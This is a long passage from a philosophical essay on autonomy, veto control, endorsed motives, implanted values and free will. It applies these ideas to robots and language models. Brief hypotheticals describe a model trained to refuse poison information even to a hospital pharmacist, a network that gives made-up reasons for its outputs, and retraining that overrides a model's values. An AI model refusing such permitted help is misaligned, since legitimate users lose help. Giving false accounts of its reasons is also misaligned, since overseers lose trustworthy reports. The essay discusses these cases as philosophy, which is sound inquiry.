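The commentary also makes a more radical objection, that mental autonomy might itself be an illusion. The objection rests on the theory that the brain works by predicting its own inputs. According to this theory, the brain starts a movement by predicting the sensations of moving and giving less weight to the evidence that the body is still at rest. If it controls attention in the same way, a person who turns from one thought to another must at first represent herself, falsely, as already attending to the second. The objection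 goes too far, because a false prediction that reliably makes itself true is a good means of control. Metzinger himself, in *The Problem of Mental Action*, calls the initiation of action a functionally adequate form of self-deception.

### Responsibility for a robot's actions

A violent fantasy that someone fails to stop usually does no harm, because imagining a blow doesn't move the arm. Brain–machine interfaces can remove this protection. In a 2012 pilot study, Ori Cohen, Doron Friedman and their colleagues had people in a brain scanner in Israel control a humanoid robot in France by imagining movements while watching video from its camera. In *Two Principles for Robot Ethics* (2013), Metzinger asks when such an operator is responsible for what the robot does.

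Metzinger calls these actions PSM-actions, after the "phenomenal self-model", his term for a person's conscious representation of herself. In a PSM-action, a mental act by the agent is the sole or central cause of an effect in the world, and an artificial device takes the place of her limbs. Under his principle of veto autonomy, the agent is responsible for such an action if she "possessed the ability to suspend or terminate this action" when it took place. This wording makes the ability sufficient for responsibility, but he also treats it as necessary when he applies the principle, holding people responsible only if they had it.

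In his main case, a man lies in a scanner and operates a distant robot whose body feels like his own. His ex-wife's new husband enters the room where the robot is. The operator feels an aggressive impulse, a short violent fantasy unfolds in his mind, and he tries to calm himself. Before he can suppress the imagined blow, the robot strikes the husband dead. The operator feels as if he never had a chance to intervene.

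Metzinger asks whether the operator really had no chance to intervene, whatever it felt like. The operator would have had a chance if a STOP button had been next to his hand, or if he had been able to cancel the first mental command with a second. Either would make him responsible, provided that he demonstrably had enough time to use it.

We can work out whether the operator has enough time to intervene as we would in the stop-signal task. Suppose, with invented figures, that the interface reads the imagined blow 300 ms after the fantasy begins and accepts no further commands, and the robot's fist lands at 900 ms. The operator realises what he is imagining at 200 ms. If he needs another 220 ms to suppress the image, he finishes at 420 ms, after the robot has received its command. If he needs 500 ms to hit the button, he hits it at 700 ms, in time to halt the fist. He is therefore responsible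 for the killing if he has the button but not if he lacks it, even though his state of mind is the same.

That verdict is fair to an operator who could not have foreseen the danger. But suppose he knew that his temper could move the robot and got into the scanner anyway, with no button to stop it. He still seems blameworthy, though he could not have stopped the blow, just as a driver who falls asleep at the wheel is to blame for setting off tired. Responsibility therefore does not strictly require the ability to stop at the time of the action. That ability may not be sufficient either, since an operator might be able to stop the robot but have no way of knowing what it is about to do. Metzinger offers the principle as a starting point for discussion and thinks autonomy and responsibility both come in degrees.

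Metzinger compares the operator to patients with anarchic hand syndrome, who cannot control one of their hands. A patient might wake at night to find her left hand trying to choke her and have to fight it off with her right. Kühn, Haggard and Brass, whom he quotes, observed in 2009 that these patients seem to retain the intention to inhibit the movement but cannot carry it out. An agent's decision to stop is useful only if it can stop the movement.

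### Objections to the criterion

Under Metzinger's definition, a veto stops an agent's own action, so stopping a process without outside help is not enough for autonomy. A circuit breaker automatically cuts off the current when it gets too high, but it does not qualify because the current is not something the breaker is doing. Metzinger also ascribes the veto to a whole system and never to one of its parts, whether the system is a person, a robot or a person linked to a robot.

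Stopping an action counts as a veto only if the stop depends on a representation of that action. A circuit breaker inside a robot, for example, might cut the power to an arm when the motor overheats. The breaker responds only to heat, so it would do the same whether the arm was stacking boxes or crushing someone's hand. Similarly, a person who faints while crossing a road stops walking because of something inside her, but nobody would call that a veto.

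An engineer could easily provide such a representation. The robot's program might store the label "lowering load" while the arm descends, with a rule that halts the arm if the label is present and the shelf below is reserved for something else. This is hardly more sophisticated than the breaker. Metzinger could reply that the representation must be conscious, as it is in his account of people, but then we could not apply the criterion to a machine without first finding out whether it is conscious. Alternatively, he could define veto control purely by what it does, which would fit his description of mental autonomy as a functional property that a machine could have in principle. The functional definition is easier to apply, but a robot with one label and one rule would meet it. Such a robot hardly governs itself, so veto control defined this way can't be sufficient for autonomy.

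Such a rule also specifies when the robot should stop, which a veto alone does not do. Critics can object that an agent needs standards for using its veto, and that these standards, rather than the veto itself, make it autonomous. Metzinger concedes that veto autonomy need not be sensitive to reasons, since a sudden emotion or an unspoken moral intuition can also trigger a veto. Requiring sensitivity to reasons would give a much stronger concept of autonomy, and he wants only the minimum required for liability. His answer is reasonable for that purpose. When a driver brakes at the wrong moment and crashes, we hold her responsible partly because she was able to brake.

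If the veto is to be a criterion of autonomy as well as liability, its defenders need to say more about the standards by which an agent vetoes its actions. Metzinger cites a model by Filevich, Kühn and Haggard in which intentional inhibition resolves conflicts between near and distant goals. The operator in the scanner wants to hurt his rival now but presumably also wants to stay out of prison, and he vetoes the action if the distant goal prevails. The distant goal is then the standard, so the agent's autonomy depends on that goal as well as the veto, and someone else may have given the agent that goal. For this reason, some philosophers look instead at whether an agent endorses its own motives.

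Another objection is that an agent that can only refuse never originates anything. Libet accepted this limitation for the conscious will. In a passage that Metzinger quotes, Libet describes initiatives "bubbling up" in the brain and the conscious will selecting some and vetoing others. He adds that this fits religious ethics, since most of the Ten Commandments tell people what not to do. Selection can still achieve a lot. The editor of a poetry magazine may never write a line, yet after ten years of rejections the magazine will reflect her taste. But she can choose only from what contributors send, so if they send only sonnets, she can't publish any other kind of poem.

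Metzinger can give a better reply, because he thinks people can do more with their mental processes than stop them. He uses the term "second-order mental action" for anything a person does to influence their own mental actions or behaviour. Examples include ending a violent fantasy, deliberately prolonging a pleasant daydream, and imposing an order on one's thoughts, as in mental arithmetic. The underlying ability also includes choosing goals and staying committed to them. An agent with all these abilities can originate a great deal, but most of it depends on abilities other than the veto. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that veto control is sufficient for autonomy, but not against the claim that it is necessary, since an agent that can begin projects may still need to be able to abandon them.

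### What a machine would need

The functional version of the criterion requires a machine to represent the action it is carrying out and to be able to use that representation to stop the action before the point of no return. The overheating robot fails the first requirement because it can stop but does not represent what it is stopping. The patient with an anarchic hand knows what her hand is doing but can no longer use that knowledge to stop it.

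Metzinger's work on mind wandering suggests that the machine must also represent its own ability to stop. People need this knowledge because their minds wander. A machine might manage without it, since a program could automatically compare every planned action with its goals and never lose track of them. On the 2015 account, however, such a program would not be vetoing its actions deliberately.

Metzinger wants criteria of autonomy that do not depend on an agent's hardware, and he considers what would follow if veto autonomy were the only one. With a general model of how intentional inhibition works, we could say precisely what it means to call a robot autonomous. Every machine with the minimum degree of mental self-determination should then count as a moral and legal subject. But a machine needs only a label and a rule to meet the functional version of this criterion, which is a good reason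 not to make it the only one.

The software agent that halts before sending its deletion command and the warehouse robot that halts with a load in the air both plausibly meet the functional version's first condition, that the machine represents what it is doing. The software agent has written out the command, including the folder's name, and the robot needs some record of where its arm is and where it is going. The second condition, that the halt depends on that representation, needs testing. One could run each machine again with a harmless action, such as deleting a folder of temporary files or lowering the load onto an empty shelf. If the machine completes the harmless action but reliably halts before completing the original one, the halt probably depends on which action the machine represents.

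A random draw fails this test, because it halts the machine equally often whatever the machine is about to do. A comparison with a longer-term goal passes, as when the software agent halts because the folder contains the only backup of files it must preserve. A programmer's rule against deleting recently changed files also passes, because the program has to check the planned deletion against the rule. The functional version requires only that the agent can stop its action, regardless of who supplied the standard, so it cannot settle whether that restraint belongs to the agent or to the programmer.

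If veto control comes in degrees, the robot has more of it over this one action, because it could still stop while lowering the load. But the software agent can abandon the larger job of freeing space if it can stop between commands.

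## Self-control, endorsed motives and values put in by others

Many philosophers think autonomy depends more on which motives an agent acts on than on whether it can stop itself. A compulsive thief may plan each theft and break it off if a guard appears. She can veto her own actions, but she uses that ability to serve a motive she would rather not have. These philosophers hold that people govern themselves by governing their motives, but they disagree about what makes a motive a person's own.

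### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known answer in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People want to do things, such as take a drug, but they also have second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. For Frankfurt, a person's will is the desire that moves her to act, and she has a second-order volition if she wants a particular desire to be her will. Not every second-order desire is a second-order volition. Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) retells Frankfurt's case of a man who wants to crave heroin because he is curious about what the craving is like, but does not want it to move him to take the drug.

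Frankfurt compared two addicts who both want the drug and also want to abstain. The unwilling addict wants to be moved by his desire to abstain, so when he gives in to the craving, he does not have the will he wants. The other addict is a "wanton", Frankfurt's term for an agent with no second-order volitions. He may think hard about how to get the drug, but he does not care which of his desires moves him.

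For Frankfurt, a person has free will when she herself brings her will into line with her second-order volitions. In a passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College, he describes someone who feels a lack of freedom because she senses that the two agree only by "a happy chance". An engineer could build a machine whose motives at both levels always agree, but the agreement would be the engineer's doing.

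Watson objects that second-order volitions are only more desires. Suppose a man on a diet wants not to be moved by his wish for cake, but also wants to be the sort of spontaneous person who is moved by such wishes. Both are desires about his desire for cake, and if he does not care which prevails, he is a wanton with respect to them. A third-order desire might favour one of them, but the same problem could arise at that level and at every level above it.

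Frankfurt anticipated this difficulty and argued that when a person commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment settles the matter at every higher level too. Watson finds this arbitrary if it just means that she refuses to consider any higher level. If the commitment itself makes the desire hers, the levels are unnecessary, because she could commit herself directly to a course of action. The objection also applies to machines. A programmer could add a component that scores an agent's drives and strengthens some of them, but it would still be unclear why the scores, rather than the drives, represented what the agent itself wanted.

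Watson's own account relies on the difference between desiring something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, yet see no good at all in doing so. Watson calls the considerations that lead a person to judge what is best her valuational system, and those that move her to act her motivational system. She acts freely to the extent that her judgements about what is best determine what she does.

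He takes a person's values to be the principles and ends she would defend, in a calm and honest moment, as making for a good life. He can then explain why they are hers. She can reject any one of them, but only on the basis of others she still accepts. If she rejected them all at once, she would have no point of view left from which to judge anything.

However, some attitudes that sound like values are not values. Watson's example is a man who was brought up to think divorce always wrong and, because of that upbringing, still recoils from it although he no longer sees any justification for staying married. A person can also fully endorse doing something that she does not think best, as when she stays at a party until four because it is fun and has no wish to be more sensible. Watson later conceded this in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), and it suggests that judging an action best is not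 quite the same as endorsing it.

### Temptation and delay

Temptation often depends on time, because a reward can look better merely by being close. In 1975 the psychiatrist George Ainslie asked why people sometimes choose the poorer of two rewards even when they seem to know both well. Das (2018), in *A Critique of Alfred R Mele's Work on Autonomous Agents*, quotes the question as part of the background to philosophical work on self-control. Ainslie's answer was that the value people place on a reward drops steeply over the first stretch of delay and more gently after that. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting and often describe it with the formula

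*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*).

*A* is the size of the reward, *D* the delay before it arrives, and *V* its value to the person now. The constant *k* measures how steeply she discounts. Suppose *k* is 0.2 per day and she can have 50 now or 100 in ten days. The 50 is worth 50 to her, and the 100 is worth only 100/3, or 33.3, so she takes the smaller reward. If both rewards are 20 days further off, the 50 is worth 50/5, or 10, and the 100 is worth 100/7, or 14.3, so she prefers to wait for the larger one.

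She can therefore change her mind without learning anything new. Three weeks ahead, she plans to wait for the 100. When the smaller reward is five days away, the two are worth the same to her (25 each), and after that she prefers the 50. Self-control here would mean keeping to her plan for the last five days. But the formula only describes how her preferences change, not which of the two is her considered judgement and which is the impulse.

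Michael Bratman's work on planning helps to settle that. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argued that an intention is a commitment and not just a strong desire. Once a woman has decided to save for a house, she stops reconsidering the decision every day. She works out how to save and rules out options that conflict with her plan, such as an expensive holiday. She can reconsider if she loses her job, but not just because she is near a travel agent. In later work, Bratman added that a person has more reason to keep to a plan if she expects that she would later be glad she kept to it and would regret giving in.

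Bratman also offered an answer to Watson's question about ownership. People have policies about which of their desires to count as reasons. For example, a man may decide never to treat his anger as a reason when he answers his colleagues' letters. Such policies link his decisions over time, and Bratman thinks they can represent his own standpoint because they help to make him one continuing agent. They are more stable than a second-order desire, which can come and go in an afternoon. But Bratman's account does not rule out a policy that someone else has put in the man's head, which would organise his life just as well.

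### An agent without temptation

Preferences need not reverse like this. Economists often assume exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each further day of delay:

*V* = *A*γ<sup>*D*</sup>.

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for what it does, normally uses this rule to weigh future rewards. If γ is 0.9 per day, a reward of 100 in ten days is worth 34.9 now, close to the 33.3 in the hyperbolic example.

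| Discounting | 50 now | 100 in 10 days | 50 in 20 days | 100 in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, *k* = 0.2 | 50 | 33.3 | 10 | 14.3 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 50 | 34.9 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 50 | 59.9 | 17.9 | 21.5 |

Adding 20 days multiplies both exponentially discounted values by the same number, γ<sup>20</sup>, so their order cannot change. An agent with γ = 0.9 takes the 50 in both cases, and one with γ = 0.95 waits in both. Neither will abandon a plan just because time has passed. The agent with γ = 0.9 is impatient, but it has not given in to temptation, because it never preferred to wait.

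This result applies to the rule, which a trained program may follow only roughly. It also covers only one kind of temptation. Das reports the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that a desire's strength depends partly on how a person pays attention to its object, and someone can weaken a desire by thinking about something else. Language models are a separate case because they learn from text by people whose preferences do reverse, and researchers have had to measure how the models discount.

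It seems possible to build an agent that is never tempted, and it is unclear whether such an agent needs self-control. Aristotle drew a similar contrast between the continent person, who resists strong appetites for things she judges she should not have, and the temperate person, who has no such appetites. He ranked the temperate person higher. As Das notes, he thought that desires obey reason less fully in the continent person than in the virtuous one.

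Autonomy cannot require people to exercise self-control, because a former smoker would then become less autonomous on the day she stopped wanting cigarettes. At most, it requires the capacity for self-control. A temperate person might never use this capacity but still have it, in that she would keep to her judgement if a craving arose. In a machine that could not have cravings, the capacity would make no difference to anything it did, so it is hard to see why autonomy should depend on it.

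But freedom from temptation does not make an agent autonomous either. Watson compares human beings with God, as traditionally conceived, and with animals. God's only source of motivation is his judgement of what is good, so he can't be tempted. Animals, as usually conceived, also have a single source of motivation, appetite and perhaps passion, and they make no value judgements that could conflict with it. Only human beings have both sources. A program that maximises one reward resembles both God and the animals in having no inner conflict. Whether it counts as perfectly free or not free at all depends on whether it judges anything to be worth pursuing.

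### Ann and Beth

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele argued that even perfect self-control is not enough for autonomy. He understands self-control as the opposite of what Aristotle called *akrasia*, or weakness of will. People show weakness of will when they intentionally, and without being compelled, do something they judge it best not to do. Das gives Mele's example of Ian, who has finished his lunch and thinks he should go back to painting his shed, but is enjoying the golf on television. He stays in his chair through one commercial break, but finally orders himself to get up, and does.

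Self-control does not always support a person's best judgement. In Mele's example, young Bruce decides to break into a neighbour's house with friends, although he judges it best not to, and then walks away at the last minute. He has shown self-control if he left because of that judgement, but if he merely lost his nerve, he may have shown weakness of will while doing the right thing. A machine that halts before a harmful action could likewise have failed at what it was trying to do.

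Mele describes an ideally self-controlled person. Her self-control extends to every part of her life, including her beliefs and emotions. She uses it whenever she thinks it appropriate, and it always works. She uses it only to support judgements and values that she holds without any weakness of will. According to Mele, she could still lack autonomy, because someone else might have given her those values.

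His best-known case involves two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Cyr gives a version of it, adapted by Matt King, in *The Parallel Manipulation Argument*. Ann works tirelessly at her teaching, research and committee duties. Beth is just as talented but enjoys other things more and does only as much work as she must. Their dean wants more from Beth, so he has psychologists find out which values make Ann so industrious. Neuroscientists then implant those values in Beth and remove the ones that compete with them. Afterwards Beth is as devoted to her work as Ann is, and when the two women reflect on their lives, both fully approve of them.

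Beth now passes Frankfurt's and Watson's tests. She wants her devotion to move her, she judges a life of hard work to be best, and she lives accordingly. Even if she also never gives in to temptation, it seems wrong to say that she governs herself, because the dean chose what she would care about.

Das argues that self-control depends on autonomy, so someone who could hold back her anger in public must already be autonomous. This may be true of ordinary people, whose self-control serves values that nobody implanted, but it does not explain Beth. If Das counts Beth as autonomous, she must accept that the dean's interference doesn't matter. If she denies that Beth has self-control, she must explain what Beth lacks, since Beth can resist an invitation to the cinema as firmly as Ann can.

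### Whether the past matters

Frankfurt thought that it did not matter where a person's motives came from. *Moral Responsibility* (Mele, 2025) quotes passages in which he held that a person is responsible for acting on a desire if she is wholeheartedly behind it and it fits well with the rest of her psychology. He would therefore treat Beth like Ann. This view has some plausibility. Suppose a kind woman discovers that she owes her kindness to a head injury at the age of four. She might be surprised, but she would hardly conclude that the kindness was not her own.

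Other philosophers agree that only the agent's present state matters, but think this state must differ between Ann and Beth. *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) discusses David Shoemaker's suggestion that implanted motives are not the victim's own because she cannot examine and change them. Weimer replies that the neuroscientists need not remove this ability. They could make the new values so central to Beth that she uses them to judge everything else. If she asks herself whether she works too much, she will answer by the standards of someone who lives for her work.

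Mele concludes that autonomy depends partly on how an agent came to be as she is. In *Autonomous Agents*, he gave an account of when an agent's possession of a value is compelled, and so not autonomous. Weimer explains that it has two main conditions. The agent acquired the value in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, which include assessing and revising her principles, and as a result she is practically unable to shed it. She is practically unable to shed a value if her own psychology stops her from doing what would free her of it and nothing else will free her. Ann may be as unable to shed her devotion as Beth is, but Ann exercised these capacities while her devotion developed.

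A desire with the right kind of history can still fail to be autonomous. Mele also imagines Alice, an addiction specialist who deliberately makes herself a heroin addict to study the experience. She later decides that the experiment is too dangerous and she should get rid of the craving, but by then she can't. Although she acquired the desire autonomously, she no longer has it autonomously. Mele proposed that an agent has a desire autonomously only if she can shed it or doesn't judge it best to do so. This condition concerns only the agent's present state, so a full theory needs conditions on both her past and her present.

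The kind of past an agent needs is harder to specify. In his 2025 paper on responsibility for actions, Mele requires only that certain things did not happen to the agent. In his main example, manipulators implant a ruthless killer's values overnight in a very nice person who worked hard to become nice, without her consent. Her old values would have kept her from even wanting to kill. The next morning, she either cannot help acting on the new values or could resist only by relying on other implanted values. Mele thinks she is not responsible for what she does that morning.

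He does not require an autonomous agent to have a past. He imagines a woman called Athena who comes into existence with a full set of beliefs, desires and values, any of which she can shed immediately. If such a being is possible, he thinks she could have her values autonomously from her first moment, since nothing was bypassed or erased to give them to her.

Children really do start with values they did not choose. Michael McKenna argues that when a child first does something for which she is at all responsible, her values are just a matter of luck, so how she got them cannot matter. Mele disagrees. He imagines manipulators who give a kind little boy called Mickey the values of a rascal overnight, and in the morning Mickey is gleefully nasty to a friend. It seems unfair to blame him, because although he was not yet responsible for his character, he had learned from the effects of his behaviour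 and had played some small part in making himself kind.

Cyr sets out an argument that ordinary people do not differ from Beth in any way that matters if causes beyond their control determine their values and choices too. If she is not responsible, then nobody in a deterministic world is. Some philosophers reply that choices are free only if nothing determines them. King responds by changing the case so that the implant gives Beth both Ann's ambition and Ann's concern for others. When Beth sees a mugging on her way to an important meeting, nothing determines whether she stops to help. Cyr finds faults in King's version, but thinks that with some changes it does create a difficulty for accounts of freedom based on undetermined choice, because both of Beth's options come from the implant. A language model that picks its words partly at random is in a similar position, because its training fixes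 how likely each word is.

### Values that come from training

Developers give a language model most of its dispositions in training. Once it has learned to produce text, they usually adjust it, for example by rewarding answers that people rate highly or that fit a set of written principles. It is debatable whether this gives the model values in Watson's sense or only tendencies that look like values. If it does give the model values, the developers deliberately put many of them there.

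Training a new model differs from what the dean did to Beth because the model has no earlier values to remove, so the condition in Mele's 2025 paper does not apply. Athena is a closer comparison, but she could shed any value she judged inadequate. A deployed model's parameters, the numbers set by training, are usually fixed, so it may argue itself out of a principle during one conversation and have the principle back at the start of the next. Under Mele's condition about shedding desires, this would matter only if the model judged it best to give up the principle, as Alice does with her craving.

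Retraining is more like the Beth case. Suppose a company uses a model as a careful editor for a year, then retrains it over a weekend to approve whatever its customers write. If the old carefulness was a value, the company has replaced it, bypassing any assessment the model might have made. Mele would still ask whether the model had helped shape its earlier character, as Mickey had helped shape his. A model that never learned from its own conduct would not have done so, and its case would be weaker than the boy's.

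Software also makes some of the philosophers' stranger examples realistic. Mele describes "minutelings", bodies that manipulators keep unconscious for years and then give a complete copy of some real person's psychology. He believes a minuteling is a different person from the original but takes no position on whether it would be responsible for its first decision. Anyone with a model's parameters can copy the model exactly and run many instances of it. Those who think history matters would need to decide whether each copy inherits the original's history.

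One could object that training resembles upbringing, since parents choose much of what a child learns to care about long before she can assess it. If values from outside defeat autonomy, hardly anybody is autonomous. This is a good argument that installed values do not always defeat autonomy, but it does not show that every way of installing them is harmless. A child can resist her parents and hear other opinions at school, and few parents get exactly the adult they intended. Developers have far more control over what a model learns, and they can change the model directly if they dislike the result. How much this matters depends on whether the model can assess its values and act on the assessment.

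Giving an agent no values and letting it choose them would not help either. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) examines Frankfurt's account through Greg Egan's story *Reasons to Be Cheerful*, in which a man with a brain implant gains the power to set how much he enjoys each thing in his life. He can like any music or any face as much as he pleases, so his existing likings no longer give him much reason to choose one setting over another. Watson's point about standpoints applies here too, since an agent can revise its values only by relying on some it already has.

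Watson's example of the man who recoils from divorce suggests that it is more useful to examine whether a trained machine's own judgement supports its aversions. Training could leave a model that refuses to discuss poisons even with a hospital pharmacist, yet agrees, whenever asked, that pharmacists ought to have the information. The aversion would then not be one of its values even by a present-structure test. But training may also have shaped the model's judgement, and a test of the model's present state alone could not reveal that.

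### Reasons the agent can give

The computer scientist John Hooker thinks that designers can choose a machine's goals without reducing its autonomy. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker 2018), a paper he later developed with Tae Wan Kim, he proposes that behaviour is autonomous when it can be explained both causally, in terms of biology or circuits, and by reasons that the agent itself can offer. A mosquito's bite has only a causal explanation. So does a hiccup, but a person who holds his breath to stop the hiccups can explain that he has often heard it works. The reasons need not be good ones, but they must make sense as an explanation of what he did.

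A predictable machine can meet this criterion. Hooker imagines a household robot whose owner knows its program well enough to work out everything it will do. One day it leaves the dishes unwashed. When the owner asks why, it explains that a mechanic found its joints starting to rust and advised it to avoid water until he could apply a coating. If the owner can routinely have such conversations with it, he can reasonably regard it as an agent. The robot doesn't need emotions, and it doesn't have to explain every movement of its arms, just as people can't explain how they brush their teeth.

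Hooker also argues that a truly autonomous machine must be ethical. He reasons that whatever justifies an action for one agent justifies it for every agent in the same position. Suppose a robot lies because deceiving someone is convenient. It must then accept that everyone should lie when deception is convenient. But if everyone did, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would no longer achieve what the robot wanted. Hooker concludes that the robot's reasoning contradicts itself and so cannot explain its behaviour, which means the lie does not count as an action under his definition.

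This goes too far. A swindler tells a widow that her savings are safe because he wants her money, which is a clear reason. He may know that his trick would fail if everyone used it, and he relies on most people not using it. Perhaps he has no good justification, but we can explain what he did and hold him to account for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the more usual view that a person can govern herself without being able to tell right from wrong. If so, an autonomous machine could be thoroughly dishonest, and making machines autonomous would not make them safe.

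Hooker concludes that people who choose to treat a machine as an agent would have to respect its autonomy, so they could not throw out a household robot just because they wanted a new one. They could repair a robot that wrecked the furniture, particularly if it consented, and he thinks a fully autonomous robot would consent. But designers could also build a robot to consent to anything, and its consent would then count for little more than Beth's approval of what the dean did to her.

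Hooker argues that designers can determine a machine's goals in advance because the machine will still act on coherent reasons, and "nature and society do the same to us." By this standard Beth is autonomous too, since she can give excellent reasons for staying late at the office. The comparison with society supports Hooker's view of a machine's first goals, since people also begin with goals they did not choose. It gives less support to secretly rewriting an agent's goals later, which society does not normally do to people and which we object to when someone does it.

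His criterion also has a problem with machines that are good at producing explanations. Hooker suggests training a neural network to "concoct reasons for its output" and then checking whether the reasons are ethical. A network could learn to give a respectable reason for anything it had already done, even if that reason had no influence on its behaviour. People do this too. For example, a man who is afraid of flying may say that he takes the train for the scenery. According to Das, Mele finds it hard to see how reasons could explain a decision if they didn't help cause it. If Mele is right, a machine must act because of the reasons it gives.

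Suppose the software agent that halted before deleting a folder says that the folder holds the only backup of some important files. This is a good reason, and Hooker would accept it if the agent could regularly give such answers. One could test whether it was the agent's actual reason by making a second backup, telling the agent about it, and giving it the same task again. If the agent still refuses to delete the folder and now gives a different reason, the backup was probably not what stopped it.

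## Goals, alternatives and control over action

On the functional view, a system is free or autonomous if other people can best explain its behaviour by treating it as having goals, real alternatives and control over its actions. Unlike Hooker's criterion, this does not depend on the reasons the agent can give for what it does. Defenders of the functional view mostly write about free will, by which they mean the capacity to choose and control what one does. This capacity is close to self-government but less demanding than Frankfurt's or Watson's version, since the agent need not endorse its goals. They also do not require a separate veto, because stopping is one of the options an agent may have.

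### Three conditions

The most developed version, in List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), sets three conditions for free will. An entity has intentional agency if it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It has alternative possibilities if it could take different courses of action. It has causal control if those states make the difference to what it does. List considers the three conditions jointly necessary and sufficient, though he allows that they may need fine-tuning. For example, someone who plans and commits a crime normally meets all three, while a sleepwalker who hurts someone does not.

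Here, a mental state has causal control over an action if it makes the difference to whether the agent acts. This means that the agent would not have acted without it, and would also have acted with it in similar circumstances. Suppose a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. She would not have raised it without that intention, and with it she would have raised her arm from any other chair in the room. The exact pattern of activity in her brain does not make the difference, because many slightly different patterns would also have raised her arm.

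Philosophers disagree about whether freedom requires alternatives. Martin Luther, refusing to renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church, allegedly said that he could do no other. Daniel Dennett, whose work inspired List's, argued in 1984 that the refusal was free anyway, because Luther was its author. List thinks Luther did have an alternative. He could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, and he was not prepared to do that.

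An agent can meet these conditions without veto control. A woman on a high diving board could climb back down, but she jumps because she wants to. She jumps freely even though she can't stop in mid-air. Metzinger could reply that most actions last longer than a jump and that people steer them throughout. A functionalist can describe this steering as a series of choices between carrying on and stopping, and an agent that makes those choices has a veto. The two views differ on agents that choose only at the start. By List's conditions, the man who cannot stop counting tiles was free when he began to count, but was no longer free once he couldn't do anything else.

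### Alternatives in a deterministic program

List argues that a deterministic program can have alternatives, even though its exact state at each moment fixes what it does next, because we can describe it at two levels. The lower level consists of billions of operations in the computer's circuits, and the higher level consists of the agent's beliefs, goals and choices. Many different states of the circuits fit the same higher-level description, and they need not all lead to the same action.

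Let *M* be the set of exact states that fit one higher-level description, and let *f*(*m*) be the action that follows from the exact state *m*. Given *m*, only *f*(*m*) is possible. Given only that the system is somewhere in *M*, the possible actions are

{ *f*(*m*) : *m* is in *M* },

and this set can have several members. List holds that free will requires alternatives in this second sense. Choices belong to the higher level, so the relevant possibilities do too.

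He also argues that these alternatives are real. Political scientists explain a vote by assuming that the voter could choose among several parties, compared them and picked one. The explanation would fail if the voter had only one option. We ask the same kind of question about machines, such as why a self-driving car went through a junction rather than stopping. If the best answer involves a choice between the two, we have reason to believe that the car had that choice.

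This account has trouble with predictable agents. List dislikes alcohol and never orders it, but he says that he could still order wine. If every exact state that fits his tastes leads to the same order, the formula gives him only one possible action. If a few of those states lead to wine, something other than his tastes, perhaps a stray fluctuation, determines what he orders, and that looks more like luck than choice. He could avoid the dilemma by leaving his tastes out of *M*, so that *M* describes only the situation he faces. His alternatives would then be the items on the menu, regardless of which one he is going to order.

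### "I can, but I won't"

John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford University and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had already defined alternatives in roughly this way. He wanted robots to have free will because he thought it would make them more useful. McCarthy (2000) distinguished between having choices and knowing that one has them. The choices that an agent *P* has in a situation *s* are all the results it can achieve there:

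*Poss*(*P*, *s*) = { *x* : *Can*(*P*, *x*, *s*) }.

To find out what an agent can achieve, we imagine disconnecting it from its surroundings and sending those surroundings our own signals in place of the agent's. The agent can bring about a result if some sequence of signals would produce it, regardless of which signals the agent would actually have sent.

McCarthy illustrates this with three simple deterministic devices. One holds a number that starts at 0. At each step it adds the number it receives from device A and twice the number it receives from device B. At the first step, A's rule makes it send 2 while B sends 0, so the total goes from 0 to 2 and is never 1. But A *can* make it 1, because sending 1 instead of 2 would do so. B cannot, because A has already added 2 and B has no way to subtract. This difference holds even though neither device could really have departed from its rule.

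This definition solves the problem of the predictable drinker. He can order wine, because saying "wine" to the waiter would bring him some. McCarthy also argues that the definition suits a program that reasons about what to do. Such a program has not yet worked out what it will do, so it can reasonably treat everything its outputs could achieve as open.

The definition can be too generous. If we replace the signals at a person's joints, he can jump over a building, because some series of joint movements would take him over it. McCarthy therefore makes the cut further inside. If we replace the signals from the nerves to the muscles, the man's muscles limit what he can do, and he can no longer clear the building. If we replace only his decisions, his knowledge limits him too, so he can't call the president's private number unless he knows it. McCarthy thinks each of these senses of "can" is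 useful for some purpose, but none of them covers compulsion. An addict can abstain in all three senses, since a decision to leave the drug alone would keep his hand still, but he cannot make that decision effective.

An agent that knows its options can do more. McCarthy borrowed the phrase "I can, but I won't" from a four-year-old, Sarah McCarthy, and wrote a version of it in logic. Let *Result*(*a*, *s*) be the situation that follows if the agent does *a* in *s*. Then

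if *Can*(*Result*(*a*, *s*), *s*) and *Result*(*a*′, *s*) is less good than *Result*(*a*, *s*), the agent will not do *a*′.

If the agent also knows that *a*′ is possible, it can represent "I can, but I won't" in a few lines of logic. He offered the example against the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who had linked free action to complexity.

Comparing alternatives gives a machine a modest kind of self-restraint. A program might have deleting a folder as an option, rank leaving the folder alone as better, and therefore leave it alone. It has not vetoed anything, because it never began to delete the folder. A designer could add a veto by making the program repeat the comparison while it acts, so that it would stop halfway if new information changed the ranking. The program still wouldn't have self-control in the sense of resisting temptation, because it always does whatever it ranks highest.

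Knowing one's options also means being able to think about them as a set. An ordinary chess program scores its moves one at a time and picks the best. A good human player notices when a position is cramped, leaving few moves that aren't disastrous, and tries to put her opponent in such a position. McCarthy wanted robots that could likewise notice when they had too few options and arrange to have more next time. This would let them manage their own freedom, which the chess program can't do.

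### Which systems qualify

McCarthy ascribed "a little free will" to the chess program, because it considers alternatives, and none to an automobile. List ascribes free will to a system only if treating it as a choosing agent is clearly better than not doing so, and therefore ascribes none to the chess program. We can explain its play by a rule that turns each board position into the next, without mentioning choice. Similarly, saying that a thermostat "chooses" to turn on the heating adds nothing to an account of its mechanism.

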